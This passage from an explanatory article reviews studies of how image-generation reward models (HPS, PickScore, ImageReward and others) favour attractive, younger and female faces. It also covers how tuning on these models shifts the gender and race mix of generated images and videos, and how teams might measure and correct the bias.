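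To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser. They matched attractive generated faces, rated 67.9 on average, against less attractive real ones, rated 34.1 on average. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67 percent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points.

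Mannering and colleagues conclude that attractiveness largely decides the winner, but the attractiveness gap was only 10 points in the second match, compared with 34 in the first. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead when both sides are equally attractive. Participants may therefore have thought the generated faces were slightly better pictures, and the 124 points probably partly reflect that preference. The researchers present the simulation as showing a possible weakness in leaderboards, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

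Reward models' scores reflect the same preferences. The study used software to edit 100 celebrity photographs, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "pale skin" or "attractive", and measured how closely the scores followed the edits.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" |
| --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

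Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for every reward model in the table except ImageReward. CLIP, from which several of these models descend, showed no such pattern, so it probably comes from the preference data. ImageReward's annotator instructions mentioned personal taste the least, which is consistent with the user study, where the fidelity wording had a smaller effect.

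These correlations are high partly because little else changed in the edited faces. In ordinary generated portraits with detailed prompts, the correlation for the other four models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the generator. At 0.35, attractiveness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in scores.

Optimizing for a reward model's score can override the prompt. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 rounds of noise optimization using HPSv2.1 raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, as rated automatically on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1's score is supposed to reflect how well an image fits the prompt, but it rose as the images moved away from what the prompt described. A reward model that favors the faces people like would poorly serve a user who needs an ordinary face, such as a casting director working on a film.

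Unlike the April study, Mannering and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights of two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both models became younger, more female and more attractive on an automatic scale. In the face generator, training commonly turned non-White faces White. The network used to score attractiveness was trained on people's ratings of photographs and may itself give young women higher scores, so the rise in attractiveness and the shift in gender may not be separate findings.

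The team tried to repair the scores afterwards. Their correction adds a multiple of the face's attractiveness *A* to the original score *S*:

corrected score = *S* + *β*₀*A* + *β*₁

Software fits *β*₀ and *β*₁ to minimize the squared change in the score plus a penalty for remaining statistical dependence on *A*. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The same network supplied *A* for both the correction and the test, so the correction removes only what that network can detect. Mannering and colleagues consider the wording of the instructions the more durable remedy. They also suggest that annotators rate separate qualities before ranking, as ImageReward's did, and take more time, although the link between slower answers and less bias was not statistically significant.

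### Men in one study, women in the other

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about the direction in which gender changes. *Bias at the End of the Score* highlights images of women that turned into images of men, while Mannering and colleagues found that faces became more feminine. In their noise experiment with 300 face images, 61 people changed from male to female and only three changed from female to male.

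Most of the conflict disappears when the results are separated by reward model. These are the April study's figures for job prompts, from *Bias at the End of the Score*:

| Score being maximized | Women relabelled as men | Men relabelled as women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| HPS | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Baseline formula | 8.8% | 3.1% |

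The large shift towards men comes from ImageReward and CLIP, the two models in this group that give little or no extra reward to attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues measured gender changes with HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In the April study, PickScore changed about as many men to women as women to men, and HPS produced a slightly larger share of women than the baseline.

The remaining difference between the two studies probably comes from their prompts. "A photo of a face" names no job, so the reward model's tendency to score some faces higher than others has more influence. "Photo of a pilot standing in front of an airplane" brings in the association between pilots and men. The search method is an unlikely cause because both studies used ReNO, though they ran it for different numbers of rounds.

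Versions of the same reward model can also have opposite preferences, as tests of HPS 2.0 and 2.1 found. The April study refers to its model only as HPS, so a developer who reads that "HPS favours men" would need to know which release the researchers ran.

### Tuning a video model

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran those tests in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, which traces bias from the annotators' choices through the reward model to the tuned generator. Their generator makes videos, but developers use the same reward models for images.

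The analysis began with pairs of images in which annotators had chosen between a man and a woman doing the same thing. In the HPS data, annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women for 11 of 18, but coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the evidence that Pick-a-Pic's users preferred women is weak.

Next, Cai and colleagues used an image model to generate pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and compared the scores. They then tuned copies of one video model on different rewards and prompted each copy for people such as "an East Asian person" without specifying gender. They also trained two reward models on 2.94 million pairs each, with the man always preferred in one set and the woman in the other. The table converts their gender measure into the share of men.

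| Reward used for tuning | Men's score minus women's (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The videos shifted in the direction of the reward model's preference in every row, but the size of the shift did not match the strength of the preference. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it shifted the videos further towards women than the reward model built to favour women did. Developers can therefore measure a reward model's preference to anticipate which way the gender mix may move, but not how far.

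Cai and colleagues chose not to build a neutral reward model because they argued it would reinforce the video model's existing male skew. Their HPSv2.1 result makes this doubtful, since a nearly neutral reward cut the share of men by 29 points.

The same study also tested T2V-Turbo-V1, a video model that other researchers had tuned using HPSv2.1 and two video-text models. It showed men in 92 percent of videos, up from 88 percent before tuning. HPSv2.1 was thus associated with fewer men in one training recipe and more men in another, so developers have to test the tuned generator itself.

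Cai and colleagues define a racial group's score as its share minus one-seventh, which cannot fall below −0.14, but their tables contain scores as low as −0.43, so the race results need recalculating. The scores are consistent if the reference is an equal split among only the groups that appeared. On that reading, White people appeared in 374 of 420 videos before tuning, 364 after HPSv2.0, 390 after HPSv2.1 and 371 after PickScore. These counts show a small increase with HPSv2.1, although the paper describes it as reducing the overrepresentation of White people. With either version of HPS, the number of groups that appeared fell from four to two.

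The closest comparison for images is Mannering and colleagues' fine-tuning with HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Both reward models shifted the generated faces towards women, as they did in Cai and colleagues' videos. The two studies used different generators, prompts and training methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that the reward models caused the shift.

### When reviewers judge quality

A human quality review can act like a reward model. In Meta's T-HITL, the second round of reviewers keeps the images with the best colour, light and composition. These criteria are closer to fidelity than to personal taste, so reviewers should be less likely to favour images with attractive faces. However, Mannering and colleagues found that people still favoured such images when judging fidelity.

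Suppose 100 images of younger women and 100 of older women, all beside a hippopotamus, pass the first review. If the quality reviewers then keep 12 images of younger women and 8 of older women, the generator still learns to draw younger women more often, even though every image in the training set looks good and is free of conflation.

A team can look for this by recording each group's pass rate in the quality round. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 12 and 8 percent, the team would need about 880 images per group, so it would have to pool reviews from many prompts.

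A lower pass rate for images of older women may come from biased reviewers or from a generator that draws older women worse. A team can test this by having reviewers judge real photographs of different people taken with the same lighting and sharpness. If the reviewers still mark down the older women, the reviewers are the cause. The team could also have some reviewers judge copies with the faces covered and see whether their decisions about light, background and composition change.

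Automatic scores create a similar problem when a correction changes the mix of people. Suppose a reward model gives pictures of men an average score of 20.5 and pictures of women 20.3, and a correction raises the share of women from 20 to 50 percent. The overall average falls from 20.46 to 20.40 although no picture has become worse, and a developer might conclude that the correction reduced quality. Developers can avoid this error by comparing scores before and after the correction separately for men and women, then combining the two results with fixed weights.

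The same fixed weights help a developer interpret a rise in score. A generator tuned on HPS could score higher by generating more images of White people, and that gain would shrink or vanish when the developer compared images within each group. This comparison would still miss changes within a group, such as women being shown as younger, so the developer would also have to compare ages, skin exposure and skin tone before and after tuning.
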